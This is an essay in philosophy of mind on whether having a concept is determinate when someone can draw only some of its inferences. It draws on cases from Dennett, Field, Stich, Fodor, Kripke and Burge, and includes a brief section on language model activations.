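# Whether there is a determinate fact about having a concept when one can draw only some of its inferences

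## The question and the terms it needs

A concept is a component of thoughts. When someone thinks that 7 is a prime number, doubts that 51 is prime, or wonders how many primes there are, each thought contains the same concept, PRIME NUMBER. (Philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals.) To possess a concept is to be able to have thoughts that contain it. People who possess PRIME NUMBER can usually also reason with it. They conclude that 35 is not prime because 5 divides it, and that a prime larger than 2 must be odd. But some people can do only part of this reasoning, or can do it at a desk but not in conversation. Philosophers disagree about whether such people possess the concept, and some deny that the question has an answer.

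### Concepts, words and thoughts

Calling a concept a "component of thoughts" leaves open what sort of thing it is. Margolis and Laurence (2023) set out three main options in *Concepts*, their entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most cognitive scientists take a concept to be a mental representation, something like a word in an inner language. Other theorists identify concepts with abilities, so having CAT might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Followers of the logician Gottlob Frege take concepts to be abstract objects, the meanings that words express and thinkers grasp.

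Whether concepts are abilities or representations affects how we think about partial cases but doesn't settle them. If concepts are abilities, it seems natural that people can have them to different degrees, just as they can swim better or worse. A representation seems to be either present or absent. But an ability can have a threshold, as we assume when we use a driving test to decide who can drive, and a representation might be available to some of a thinker's mental processes and not to others.

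A concept differs from the information that a thinker stores with it. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reserves "concept" for the representation and calls the information a "conception". For PRIME NUMBER, the conception might include a rough definition, the examples 2, 3, 5 and 7, and a memory of crossing out multiples on a grid. Shea reports that people draw on different parts of this information on different occasions. Psychologists had looked for a single body of information that people rely on whenever they use a given concept, but the experiments went against them. Some unevenness across settings is therefore normal in competent thinkers and does not by itself count against anyone's having a concept.

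Knowing a word is different from having a concept. A parrot can learn to squawk "cold" when the temperature drops, much as a thermostat switches on the heating. Brandom, explaining Wilfrid Sellars's view, says that neither has the concept, because grasping a concept requires practical mastery of inferences. Concepts may also occur without words. Margolis and Laurence describe birds that hide food in thousands of places and retrieve the perishable items first. Those that have stolen from other birds also move their stores if another bird has watched them hide the food. Many philosophers explain this behavior by attributing concepts of food types and locations to the birds, though others attribute only some lesser kind of representation. So saying "prime number" fluently does not show that a pupil has the concept, and a pupil who forgets the term may still have it.

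The definition of possession as an ability to have certain thoughts is close to the one Fodor defended in *Having Concepts*, that to have the concept C is to be able to think about Cs "as such". Colin McGinn objects in *Fodor on Concept Possession* that a man with a splitting headache may be unable to think about prime numbers and yet keep the concept, just as a paralysed man keeps his legs. This objection works against a strict reading of "able". On a looser reading, the man still has the ability, but the headache stops him from using it. One might explain a pupil's failure under pressure the same way.

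"Possesses the concept" also has a stronger use. *A puzzle about concept possession* (2005) distinguishes an undemanding sense, in which anyone with a belief about Fs possesses the concept of Fs, from a sense in which the possessor knows what Fs are. Being able to have thoughts that contain the concept is possession in the undemanding sense. Verdejo (2018), in *Fully Understanding Concept Possession*, similarly distinguishes possession, which he treats as all-or-nothing, from understanding, which can be partial. He defines possession as all-or-nothing from the outset, so his usage is not evidence that it is. But it does show that one can accept degrees of understanding without accepting degrees of possession.

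Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint in 1982 as a condition on having a concept. It concerns which thoughts a person can have, whether or not she reasons well with them. Under the constraint, anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G". A child who can think that 7 is prime and that 12 is even must therefore be able to think that 7 is even, although that is false. A child who has learnt "two, three, five, seven" as the list of primes but cannot make sense of the question "Is 91 prime?" fails the constraint.

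Philosophers dispute how much the constraint should demand. *The generality of particular thought* argues against a strong version and for a weaker one that covers "some reasonable range" of things and properties. Unless someone can specify how wide that range must be, it will be unclear whether a thinker satisfies the constraint if she meets it for small numbers but not for large ones.

### Drawing the inferences

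Inferential competence with a concept is the ability to draw the inferences that lead to judgements containing it and the inferences that follow from those judgements. The full list for AND is short: from "it is raining" and "it is cold" one may infer "it is raining and it is cold", and from that, either part.

The concept PRIME NUMBER is a more complex case. A whole number n is prime if it is greater than 1 and its only positive divisors are 1 and n. This definition lets us infer "29 is prime" from "only 1 and 29 divide 29", which is an inference to the judgement that a number is prime. Inferences from that judgement include the step from "p is prime and p divides a × b" to "p divides a or p divides b". There is no end to such consequences, since mathematicians keep proving new ones. Everyone's competence is therefore incomplete in a trivial sense, and any test for having the concept has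 to select which inferences to include.

Shea also points out that a thinker can hold an inference either as a stored fact or as a disposition to pass straight from "x is a whale" to "x is a mammal". A pupil could recite the fact that primes above 2 are odd without ever using it.

In *Thoughts Without Masters*, Greenberg (2000) uses the term "achievement view" for the idea that a thought involves a concept only if the thinker is disposed to meet some condition associated with that concept, such as making certain inferences. According to Greenberg, most leading theories of mental content presuppose this view. Fodor rejects it. Those who accept it still have to say which inferences matter. A summary on the research index PhilPapers divides them into localists, who think that a small number of inferences fix the identity of a concept, and holists, who think that many or all do. If a holist requires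 all of them, hardly anyone possesses PRIME NUMBER. A localist can be more lenient but has to pick out the few that count. The psychologist Susan Carey's work on DIVISION, which Shea describes, offers a model. Children acquire a small group of ideas together, the key one being that repeated division makes a quantity smaller but never brings it to zero. Few children will have only some of the crucial inferences if they acquire them together, but many will if they acquire them one at a time.

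*Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions* holds that to possess AND is to infer in accordance with certain rules under certain circumstances, one of which is that the thinker is actually considering the inference. Someone who fails to draw an inference because they are asleep or distracted is therefore not an exception to the theory. A theory of this kind depends heavily on which circumstances it lists, because a failure outside them does not count against the thinker's having the concept.

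### Gaps, errors and settings

Competence with a concept can be partial because it has gaps, because it contains errors, or because it is present in some settings and absent in others. Verdejo distinguishes suspending judgement about whether a concept applies (a gap) from applying it wrongly (an error). The difference matters because an error can suggest that the thinker has another concept in mind. For example, a pupil who calls 9, 15 and 21 prime may be thinking ODD NUMBER and using the wrong word for it. Being unsure whether 91 is prime doesn't suggest that the pupil has a different concept in mind.

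A large set of measurements from India shows that whether someone can do a calculation can depend on the setting. For *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (2025), Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent undercover buyers to 201 children who worked in markets in Kolkata. A buyer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, then pay the 37 rupees with a 200-rupee note. In each of three such purchases, at least 95% of the children got the sums right by their second try, most of them without paper. When the same children took a standard school test, only 54% could do its two-digit subtractions, so at least two in five had worked out the change correctly in the market but could not subtract on the test.

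When the researchers put division problems to the children orally, in the same abstract form, only 3% solved them, against 32% on paper, so writing was not the main obstacle. In Delhi, Banerjee and colleagues found the reverse pattern among schoolchildren who had never sold goods. 56% of them solved the written division, against 15% of the working children there, but only about 60% could work out the amount due in a pretend market, even with pen and paper and no time limit.

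The study measured skills, so any conclusion about concepts takes a further step. A child who finds the change by counting up from 37 to 200 may not be doing subtraction in the school test's sense. The scores are equally consistent with a single competence that some settings block and with two separate competences.

In an invented case, one pupil shows all three kinds of partiality. She is learning PRIME NUMBER, and her teacher sets her ten test inferences, some leading to the judgement that a number is prime and some following from it. In writing, she draws 8 of the 10. One miss is an error, in which she counts 1 as prime because nothing divides it except 1 and itself. The other is a gap. She has no idea whether a prime that divides a × b must divide a or b, so she leaves the line blank. When the teacher then puts the same ten to her aloud, without paper, she draws 5.

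These figures describe her inferential competence on one test. They do not yet measure possession of the concept, because her scores would have been different on easier or harder items. With a pass mark of 7, she would count as having the concept in writing but not aloud, but only because the teacher chose that mark.

### What might be unclear about the pupil

The pupil's case resembles several others in which the uncertainty has a different source. For example, a competent speaker may be unable to say whether a man with thinning hair is bald. She fully possesses the concept BALD, but the concept is vague, and hesitating over such men is part of using it well. PRIME NUMBER has no borderline cases, since every whole number either is prime or is not. So if it is unclear whether the pupil possesses PRIME NUMBER, the uncertainty does not come from that concept. It might come from the word "possesses",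 if that word is vague in the way "bald" is, and theories of vagueness would then apply to her case.

Alternatively, there may be a definite fact about whether the student has the concept, but her teacher does not know it. She may have the concept but lose her place when she cannot see the numbers, or she may lack it and have picked up tricks that work on paper. Further tests would help the teacher find out, such as letting her take notes during the oral questions or giving her numbers she has not seen before.

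If having a concept came in degrees, someone who knew everything about the pupil would say that she has the concept in part, or has more of it than she did last month, and would leave nothing out. The philosopher André Abath offers one way to make sense of this. He analyses having the concept of arthritis as knowing what arthritis is, and a person can know in part what something is.

There may also be no fact at all, in which case even complete knowledge of the pupil would not answer the question, and a degree would be as much of an invention as a yes. It is easy to draw this conclusion merely from not knowing the answer. In 1975 Donald Davidson observed that we say a dog knows its master is home, and asked whether it also knows that Mr Smith, who is the master, is home. Margolis and Laurence quote him as saying that we have no real idea how to "settle, or make sense of" such questions. If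 the questions make no sense, they have no answer, but they may have one even if nobody can settle them. Margolis and Laurence reply that Davidson in effect asks for proof, where scientists ask only for the best explanation of the animal's behaviour, and that even a speaker's words do not guarantee a correct interpretation. This is a good reply to an argument from lack of evidence, but it leaves open whether every question of this form has an answer.

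Philosophers can accordingly give four answers about the pupil who scores 8 and 5:

- There is a yes-or-no fact. Either she can think that 7 is prime or she cannot, and the scores are evidence about which. McGinn holds a view of this kind: people get better at thinking, he writes, but not at possessing concepts.
- She possesses the concept to a degree. Whoever says so owes an account of what the degree measures, given how much the scores depend on the choice of items.
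- The fact is relative to a context. She possesses the concept in written work and lacks it in oral work, and there is no further fact about whether she possesses it apart from any context.
- There is no fact. One can describe what she does, and what goes on in her when she does it, and neither "yes" nor "no" is then correct.

### Activations

Similar questions arise about language models, whose inner workings researchers can inspect directly. A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers, that predicts how a text continues. It turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called a vector, and each layer computes new vectors from the previous layer's. These intermediate numbers are the activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights, the numbers that determine how each layer calculates, stay fixed after training.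 Researchers can read and change activations while the model runs. *Concept Layers* (2025), for example, proposes adding layers in which each number corresponds to something a person can name, so that a user can change what the model does by altering one of those numbers.

Interpretability research aims to reverse-engineer the algorithms that a model has learned, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025). The survey covers work in which one language model writes descriptions of the parts of another. Other researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to find properties of the text in a network's activations. "Concept" has a less demanding meaning in this literature than in philosophy. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines a concept as a hidden variable behind the text whose values are attributes that people can recognise, such as tense,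 plurality or sentiment. A network can represent a concept in that sense by carrying information about plurality in its activations, whether or not it can think that anything is plural.

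## 1969 to 1987: cases in which no answer seems forced

A five-year-old says, "Daddy is a doctor." Suppose she knows that he works at a hospital and makes people better, but has never heard of medical degrees and could not tell a doctor from a quack. Daniel Dennett used a child like this in *Content and Consciousness* (1969) to ask how much someone has to understand before she believes what she says. Over the next two decades, other philosophers described more cases in which the facts don't seem to settle whether someone has a particular belief or concept.

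One can ask whether the child has the concept DOCTOR, or assume that she expresses some concept with the word "doctor" and ask which one. If nothing settles whether that concept is DOCTOR or the simpler HOSPITAL WORKER, then nothing settles whether she has DOCTOR, though she clearly has a concept. But if there is no simpler candidate and she just understands very little, the only open question is whether she has DOCTOR.

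### The child who says "Daddy is a doctor"

Dennett came back to the child decades later in a short talk, Big Think's *Who's Your Daddy?*. In steps, his argument is roughly this:

1. The child believes that her father is a doctor only if she has the concept DOCTOR.
2. She has DOCTOR only if she understands what doctors are.
3. Her understanding grows over the years. She learns what doctors do, later that they have to pass examinations, later still that some people only pretend to be doctors. None of these lessons marks the point at which she starts to understand.
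4. So for some years it is neither simply true nor simply false that she believes her father is a doctor.

Dennett concludes that belief comes in degrees because comprehension does. These are not degrees of confidence, since the child may be quite sure that her father is a doctor and still know too little about doctors to believe it "full bore".

Some philosophers reject the second step. In 1979, Tyler Burge used the example of a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh to argue that people can have a concept they partly misunderstand. If he is right, the child may have the concept DOCTOR from early on, with only her knowledge of doctors growing over the years.

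Even with the second step, the conclusion does not follow from the growth alone. A process with no natural stopping point could still contain a sharp line that nobody can find, the child could have the concept to a degree, or there could be no fact about whether she has it in the middle years. Dennett holds that she has it to a degree, arguing that most everyday concepts, including BELIEF, have fuzzy edges.

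He adds that perhaps nobody ever believes anything full bore. This is harder to accept, because he seems to treat complete knowledge as the standard for having a concept, and everyone's knowledge is incomplete. A surgeon with thirty years' experience may not know how doctors qualify in Peru, but that hardly makes it doubtful that she has the concept DOCTOR.

### Newton's "mass"

In his 1973 paper "Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference", Hartry Field asked which of two quantities Isaac Newton was talking about when he used the word "mass". Nobody doubts Newton's competence, and he used the word with great success. But physicists after Einstein distinguish two quantities where Newton had one. A body's rest mass does not depend on its speed. Its relativistic mass is its rest mass divided by √(1 − v²/c²), where v is its speed and c the speed of light, so it grows as the body speeds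 up.

1. Newton held that momentum is mass times velocity. That is true of relativistic mass and false of rest mass.
2. He also held that a body's mass does not depend on its motion. That is true of rest mass and false of relativistic mass.
3. Nothing else in his use of the word favours one quantity over the other.
4. Nor did the word denote nothing at all, since much of what Newton said about mass was true.
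5. So "mass" *partially denoted* each quantity and fully denoted neither.

The third step is plausible because the two quantities hardly differ at the speeds Newton dealt with. At the Earth's orbital speed, about 30 kilometres a second, they differ by about five parts in a billion.

Field then gave a rule for sentences that contain such a word. The sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. (Philosophers call a rule of this kind "supervaluation", a term that Bas van Fraassen had introduced in 1966.)

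| Statement | Read as rest mass | Read as relativistic mass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun has more mass than the Earth | true | true | true |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true | neither |
| A body's mass is the same however fast it moves | true | false | neither |
| The last two statements joined by "and" | false | false | false |

The last row is right, though it looks odd for a conjunction to be false when neither of its halves is. No quantity has both of the properties that Newton gave to mass, so he was wrong to assert both, even if neither claim can be singled out as the mistake.

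In a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field gives a similar account of people before Newton, who did not distinguish mass from weight. A 10-kilogram stone on the Moon weighs about 16 newtons, less than the roughly 49 newtons that a 5-kilogram stone weighs on Earth. Field holds that there is no fact about which of these stones is heavier in the pre-Newtonian sense. But a stone that exceeds another in both mass and weight is determinately heavier. The indeterminacy is therefore limited to cases where comparing by mass and comparing by weight give different answers, and most of what people said about heavy things in the past was as true or false as it seemed.

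Partial denotation is indeterminacy about which concept someone has, not whether they have one, since nobody would say that Newton lacked a concept of mass. Field illustrates this more plainly with an example borrowed from Robert Brandom. An isolated community of English speakers works out the theory of complex numbers and calls the two square roots of −1 "/" and "\". We call them i and −i. Any purely mathematical sentence keeps its truth value if one swaps i and −i throughout, so nothing in the community's mathematics could show whether "/" means i or −i. Even if their mathematical competence has no gaps or errors, nothing settles which root they mean by "/".

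One can apply Field's rule to Dennett's child. Suppose her use of "doctor" fits both DOCTOR and HOSPITAL WORKER. If her father is a hospital physician, "Daddy is a doctor" is true on both readings, so it is true even though nothing settles which thought she expresses. If she says the same of a hospital porter, her statement is true on only one reading, so it is neither true nor false. This treatment works only if there are definite rival concepts that fit what she does about equally well. It does not cover a child who merely repeats a sentence she has heard.

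Someone might reply that there is a fact about what "heavier" meant, but we can't know it. Field discusses a short argument for this, which he credits chiefly to Timothy Williamson. Either Joe is rich or he is not. If he is, it is a fact that he is, and if he is not, it is a fact that he is not. So there is a fact either way. The same argument applies to "heavier" and to whether the child has DOCTOR. Field finds the conclusion unbelievable, so he thinks one of the steps must be wrong. If the conclusion were true, the question about "heavier" would be like a question about the inside of a black hole, which has an answer that nobody could find. He points out that physicists rely on the difference between there being no fact and our having no access to one. Hendrik Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but they disagreed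 about whether there was a fact to verify.

This defence shows that "there is no fact" is a different claim from "nobody can know", but not which is true of a given thinker. Field has a positive reason to say there is no fact in the cases of "mass" and "heavier", because we can now name both candidates, check past usage against each, and find that the evidence supports them about equally. Dennett gives no comparable reason in the case of the child.

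### Mrs T

Stephen Stich's example is Mrs T, who had worked for his family when he was a boy. He tells her story, somewhat idealised, in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. The assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her as a young woman, and in her sixties she still talked about it and its effects on the politics of the day. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. She forgot who had won recent elections, then what a president does, then who George Washington was.

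A few weeks before her death, someone asked her what had happened to McKinley. She answered that he was assassinated, but she did not remember whether he was alive or dead. She could not say what an assassination is, whether assassinated people die, or what dying is. When the questioner asked about McKinley again, she repeated that he was assassinated.

Stich aimed the case at a theory on which beliefs are sentences stored in the head, and on which the identity of a belief depends on how its sentence would interact with other mental states, with perception and with behaviour. His argument goes as follows:

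1. The sentence "McKinley was assassinated" is still stored in Mrs T's head, although nearly everything else she knew about assassination and death is gone.
2. Only her memory has suffered. If one put the lost sentences back, the surviving one would combine with them just as it used to.
3. So by the theory's standard it is the same belief as before, and she still believes that McKinley was assassinated.
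4. Nearly everyone Stich asked said that she does not.
5. So our ordinary notion of belief takes account of the other beliefs a person actually has, as well as the inferences she would draw if she had them.

The argument is about belief, so applying it to concepts takes a further step. Someone can have the concept ASSASSINATION without believing that McKinley was assassinated, if she has never heard of him or doubts the story. But Mrs T affirms the sentence "McKinley was assassinated" sincerely and without hesitation. If she nevertheless lacks the belief, the most likely reason is that she no longer has the concept it requires.

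Mrs T has lost thousands of beliefs, including the belief that assassinated people are dead. A second woman might forget Washington, the Senate and what presidents do, but remember that an assassin kills someone and that the dead do not come back. Most people would probably say that she still believes McKinley was assassinated. So the verdict on Mrs T may depend on a few central connections between beliefs, and her case does not show that every belief a person holds contributes to the identity of all the others.

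In the next chapter, *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich asks when Mrs T stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated. He says that she clearly believed it before her illness and clearly did not by the time of the conversation, but that no point in between is a comfortable place to draw the line. He also imagines a series of subjects, Dave1 to Dave9, who reason less and less normally. We become less and less willing to describe their beliefs in our own words, but again there is no obvious point at which to stop doing so. The Daves resemble the pupil learning PRIME NUMBER more closely than Mrs T does, because they differ from one another in inferential competence.

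Such a series can have clear cases at both ends even if it has no boundary, so it does not follow that there was never a fact about what Mrs T believed. Suppose, for simplicity, that she starts with a thousand beliefs about death and assassination and loses them one at a time. No single loss seems to take her from having the concept to lacking it. Similarly, no single hair makes the difference between a full head of hair and a bald one, yet some men are bald and others are not. At most, the absence of a boundary shows that there is no fact about some of the cases in the middle.

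### Similarity to the speaker

Stich's own explanation casts doubt on the two ends in another way. He proposes that when we say "Mrs T believes that McKinley was assassinated", we mean, roughly, that she is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead us to say "McKinley was assassinated". States can be similar in how they interact with other states, in the beliefs that surround them, or in what the words used to express them refer to. The context of the conversation determines how much each kind of similarity counts, just as the Soviet Union is more like Canada in a conversation about climate and more like Cuba in one about political systems.

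Stich illustrates the effect on belief with a girl called Alice, who can recite "E = mc²" but knows no physics. Two quiz show producers want to keep her from winning the grand prize. One suggests asking her what E equals in Einstein's equation, and the other objects that she knows it. In that setting the objection sounds true. If the story instead requires Alice to use the equation to solve a problem, we are inclined to say that she doesn't believe it at all.

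In a second scene, Mrs T sees a man she cares for apparently suffering electric shocks. She is told that the red button will stop them if McKinley was assassinated, and the green button will stop them if he was not. She rushes to the red button. Stich finds it almost impossible to deny that she does this because she believes that McKinley was assassinated. If he is right, the answer to whether she has the belief can change even at the end of her illness, where her gradual loss alone had led to a clear "no".

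But we can learn little about the concept ASSASSINATION from her choice of button. To choose correctly, she has to match the sentence she remembers with one half of the instruction and do what that half requires. Someone who had picked up the sentence "McKinley was blorted" without knowing what "blorted" means could do the same when told to press red if McKinley was blorted. Mrs T evidently takes the sentence she remembers to be true and can reason with it as a whole, but her action doesn't show that she understands its parts.

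Even if Stich is right that what we can truly say shifts with context, it doesn't follow that there is no fact in any given context. He makes this point himself in reply to the objection that a theory based on similarity would make every ascription vague. A gallery visitor who calls two portraits "very similar" is speaking loosely, but an expert who says the same of a Rembrandt and a forgery after examining both under a microscope is speaking precisely. By the same reasoning, "Alice knows that E = mc²" can be true in the producers' meeting and false in a physics class. This supports the view that facts about possession are relative to a context and leaves fewer cases to support the view that there is no fact.

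Some cases remain unsettled even when the context is clear. Stich imagines future scientists whose theory of hydrogen differs radically from ours, and asks whether they share our belief that the airship *Hindenburg* exploded because it was filled with hydrogen. He reports that most people without a theory to defend want to say "yes and no". Philosophers who heard such cases often asked him what the content of the belief was, if it was not ours. He answered that the question makes no sense until someone defines "content". Stich went further than Dennett on the question of which belief someone has. He doubted that the everyday practice of ascribing beliefs involves contents over and above our ways of describing people.

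All this depends on intuitions that Stich collected informally from students, colleagues and other acquaintances. He says these intuitions shift easily and that he would be uncomfortable resting his case on them alone. Stich had also argued that, in the everyday sense of belief, what someone believes depends partly on things outside their head, such as whom a name refers to, but a later empirical study by Hewson found that people's judgements favoured the opposite view. That result bears more on his cases about reference than on Mrs T, but it is also a reason not to generalise from his informal sample.

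### Fodor's replies

Jerry Fodor thought arguments like Stich's threatened psychology, and in *Psychosemantics* (1987) he tried to counter the threat by arguing against meaning holism. He defined this as the doctrine that the content of a belief depends on everything the believer takes to be relevant to its truth. No two people agree about all of that, so if holism were true, people would share a belief only by accident, and psychologists could not state laws about everyone who believes a given thing. Fodor called the arguments from holism disturbing but inconclusive.

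Fodor also considered a compromise on which people can share a belief to a greater or lesser degree. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, quote him dismissing it as a "yucky solution". He argued that a belief can match to degree 0.9 only if something would count as a perfect match. Suppose two people think that Maria Callas was a better singer than Renata Tebaldi, but only one of them treats the opinion of the broadcaster Robert J. Lurtsema as evidence. Fodor argued that holism requires us to choose which of them is the ideal believer against whom everybody else should be measured, but provides no way to choose.

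Jones and colleagues answer that he attacked a version of holism nobody held. On the version they defend, two beliefs differ in content only if the beliefs around them differ substantially, so admirers and critics of Lurtsema can both believe that Callas was better. They compare believing something with being an echidna. The ancestors of today's echidnas become less echidna-like the further back one goes, and no principled line separates the first echidna from its parents, but biologists still make generalisations about echidnas.

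This is a good answer to the demand for an ideal believer, because the clear cases that a classification needs don't have to be perfect specimens. But it gives Fodor part of what he wanted, since it leaves most ordinary beliefs fully determinate and limits the indeterminacy to the beliefs of people like Mrs T.

Fodor gave a more direct response in his 2004 paper on having concepts. The arguments about the child and Mrs T depend on the assumption that having a concept involves knowing or being able to do certain things. Fodor held that it involves only being able to think about the things in question as such. The words "as such" matter because someone can think about her grandmother's favourite animals, which happen to be dogs, without thinking about them as dogs. On this view, Mrs T's answers are evidence about whether she can think about assassinations as such, but being able to give the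 right answers is not part of having the concept.

Fodor would not define having a concept by the inferences a person accepts, because he thought such a definition was circular. Suppose that having the concept AND consists in accepting the few inferences that lead to and from "p and q". A person might accept them by reflex, or because of a strange disease, without understanding them. So the definition must also require that she accept them for the right reason, namely that "p and q" is true just when both parts are. But to have that reason, she must already understand "p and q" as a conjunction, and for that she needs AND, the concept the definition was supposed to explain.

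Christopher Peacocke had tried to avoid the circle by requiring that the thinker find the inferences compelling because of their form. Fodor asked what "form" means. If it means logical form, the thinker must already grasp AND to recognise it. If it means only the arrangement of the symbols, it is the wrong thing to appeal to, since the inferences are valid because of what "and" means.

The argument rests on Fodor's claim that people must understand a sentence before they can draw inferences from it. Defenders of inferential accounts deny this, holding that understanding a sentence consists partly in using it in inferences, so that neither comes first. Fodor knew of this reply and said it did not move him, which leaves the two sides at a standoff. Even if he is right that defining possession of a concept by inferences is circular, inferences can still be used to test for it. A teacher who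 already has AND can treat a pupil's inferences as evidence of whether the pupil has it, just as a doctor can treat a fever as evidence of infection without defining infection as fever.

Fodor's second objection bears on people who do better in one setting than in another. Nobody can recognise blue things in every condition, so an account based on abilities has to specify favourable ones. But conditions that favour recognising one thing may not favour recognising another. Blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight, and night-flying birds at night. Someone who can do each at the right time might be unable to recognise a blue night-flying bird at any time. Yet anyone who can think BLUE and NIGHT-FLYING BIRD can combine the two. Fodor concluded that having the concepts cannot consist in having the abilities. This counts against identifying possession with success in a chosen setting, but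 it does not exclude explaining possession by a more general capacity that shows itself differently in different settings.

If inferences and recognition do not make a concept the concept it is, something else must. Fodor's answer was *informational atomism*. According to Jacob's *Coping with informational atomism* (2020), Fodor held that a mental symbol means DOG because, as a matter of natural law, dogs cause it to occur. The theory is "atomist" because having one concept does not require having any other. One can have WATER without H2O, although water is H2O, and TWO without PRIME, although 2 is necessarily a prime number. On this theory, no inference on the teacher's list of ten is required for the pupil in the earlier example to have PRIME NUMBER.

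It is less clear whether the theory gives a yes-or-no answer in the difficult cases. A lawful link between assassinations and a symbol in Mrs T's head would presumably have to depend on something she knows or can recognise, and she has little of that left. The child's link to doctors may depend on recognising white coats or on asking her mother. Such links can vary in reliability, so an atomist can face the same gradual series of cases as everyone else. It is also not obvious how prime numbers could cause anything. Jacob objects more generally that the theory needs an unwieldy range of properties to figure in laws. Fodor himself granted his opponents that there may be no real fact about whether colour-blind people can have the concept RED, but added that nothing in his argument depended on it.

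### Plus and quus

Fodor's paper also contains a pair of concepts that no sorting test could tell apart, TWO and THE ONLY EVEN PRIME. Anyone who picks out the number 2 has picked out the only even prime, and this would be so in any possible situation. The concepts are still different, and a child can have the first without the second. Stainton and Viger (2000), in *Review of Concepts*, summarise Fodor's theory as saying that the difference between two concepts that apply to the same things is in the head. Unlike TWO, THE ONLY EVEN PRIME contains PRIME as a part.

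In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asked whether anything in the head could determine what a person means by a word. He imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and who now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5 if she wants to use "plus" as she did before, because she had always meant *quus* by it. For any x and y, x quus y is x + y when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

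1. Every sum she has ever worked out fits plus and quus equally well, because the two differ only for numbers she has not yet met.
2. The instructions she once gave herself do not help. If she told herself to count two heaps together, the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant something that also changes at 57.
3. Her dispositions do not settle the matter either. They are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to take in during a lifetime, and they include dispositions to make mistakes.
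4. No other fact about her does better.
5. So there is no fact about whether she meant plus or quus.

Suppose someone has worked out 1,000 sums and got 20 of them wrong. Addition fits 980 of her answers. A function defined to give exactly the answers she gave, errors included, fits all 1,000. If we choose the function that fits best, we will conclude that she never made a mistake and never meant addition. To avoid that conclusion, we must treat the 20 answers as errors, but they are errors only if she meant addition. The pupil who counted 1 as prime raises the same problem. PRIME NUMBER OR 1 fits all nine of the answers she wrote down, while her teacher's concept fits only eight.

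One can reply that people know more about addition than a list of sums. The woman may believe that adding a positive number always gives a larger result, which rules out quus, because 60 quus 3 is 5. The sceptic will reinterpret "always" and "larger" too, so this reply doesn't refute him outright. Still, general principles exclude far more candidates than individual answers do. A teacher who wonders which concept a pupil has would learn more by asking her why 1 should count as prime than by giving her another page of numbers.

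Kripke argued by elimination, so the fourth step is the vulnerable one. George Bealer later proposed a fact that Kripke's list omits, about what a thinker would find true if her understanding and circumstances were good enough. Fodor's natural laws are another candidate, but Jacob describes a problem they have with mistakes. If a symbol means HORSE because horses cause it, and a cow on a dark night sometimes causes it too, the theory has to explain why the symbol does not mean HORSE OR COW ON A DARK NIGHT.

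The quus problem concerns which concept someone has, and it arises even if the woman in the example is an excellent calculator. If Kripke's sceptic is right about her, he is right about everyone who has ever added. No one would determinately have PLUS, whether a professor of mathematics or a child halfway through learning to add. The argument therefore cannot show that partial competence is a special source of indeterminacy. Anyone who thinks there is no fact about Mrs T late in her illness, but a clear fact about her at forty, needs a reason that applies only to the later case.

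## 1979 to 2018: whether partial understanding is enough for possession

Mrs T and the child who calls her father a doctor understand very little, but that makes them hard cases only if having a concept requires understanding it. In "Individualism and the Mental" (1979), Burge denied that having a concept requires full understanding, and later philosophers disagreed mainly about how far to follow him.

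### The patient with arthritis in his thigh

Burge's argument has three steps:

1. A man has had arthritis for years. He knows that he has it in his wrists and fingers and that it stiffens the joints. When his thigh begins to hurt, he tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread there. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, so he cannot have it in his thigh. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong.
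2. Imagine the same man, with the same bodily history and the same experiences up to that visit, in a community that uses "arthritis" more widely. Doctors there apply the word to various rheumatoid ailments, including some that affect the thigh.
3. In that community "arthritis" does not mean arthritis. When the man says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, which contains a different concept, and the belief is true.

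The man is internally the same in both communities, so which concept he has must depend partly on how other people use the word. The argument is famous for that conclusion, but it also relies on the claim that the man in the first community has the concept ARTHRITIS despite understanding it only partially, since he is wrong about where arthritis can occur. Abath (2020), in *Incomplete Understanding of Concepts and Knowing in Part What Something Is*, quotes Burge's remark that listing the concepts to which this applies would be "largely a matter of patience".

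The man reacts to the doctor's correction like someone who has learnt something about his leg. This counts against the objection that he had a broader concept all along, say THARTHRITIS, which also covers the thigh. If he had, his belief would have been true and the doctor would only have taught him how to use a word. Verdejo adds that people would share very few concepts if every misunderstanding produced a new one. His example is Sally, who does not believe that sponges are animals. She would lack ANIMAL and have a private concept, TANIMAL, which applies to every animal except sponges. She and a biologist who argued about sponges would not really disagree, since each would be right by their own concept.

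The pupil who is learning PRIME NUMBER could have belonged to a community that counted 1 as a prime. Christian Goldbach did so in 1742, and D. N. Lehmer's table of primes still began with 1 in 1914. If she had learnt the word from a teacher who followed that convention, she would have been right to call 1 prime, and she would have been using a slightly different concept. PRIME NUMBER OR 1 fits her written answers better than PRIME NUMBER does, but if Burge is right, this does not matter, because she means by "prime" what her teacher and today's mathematicians mean. On his view, she has PRIME NUMBER and has made a mistake about 1. She also has it when she answers aloud, since she belongs to the same community in both settings.

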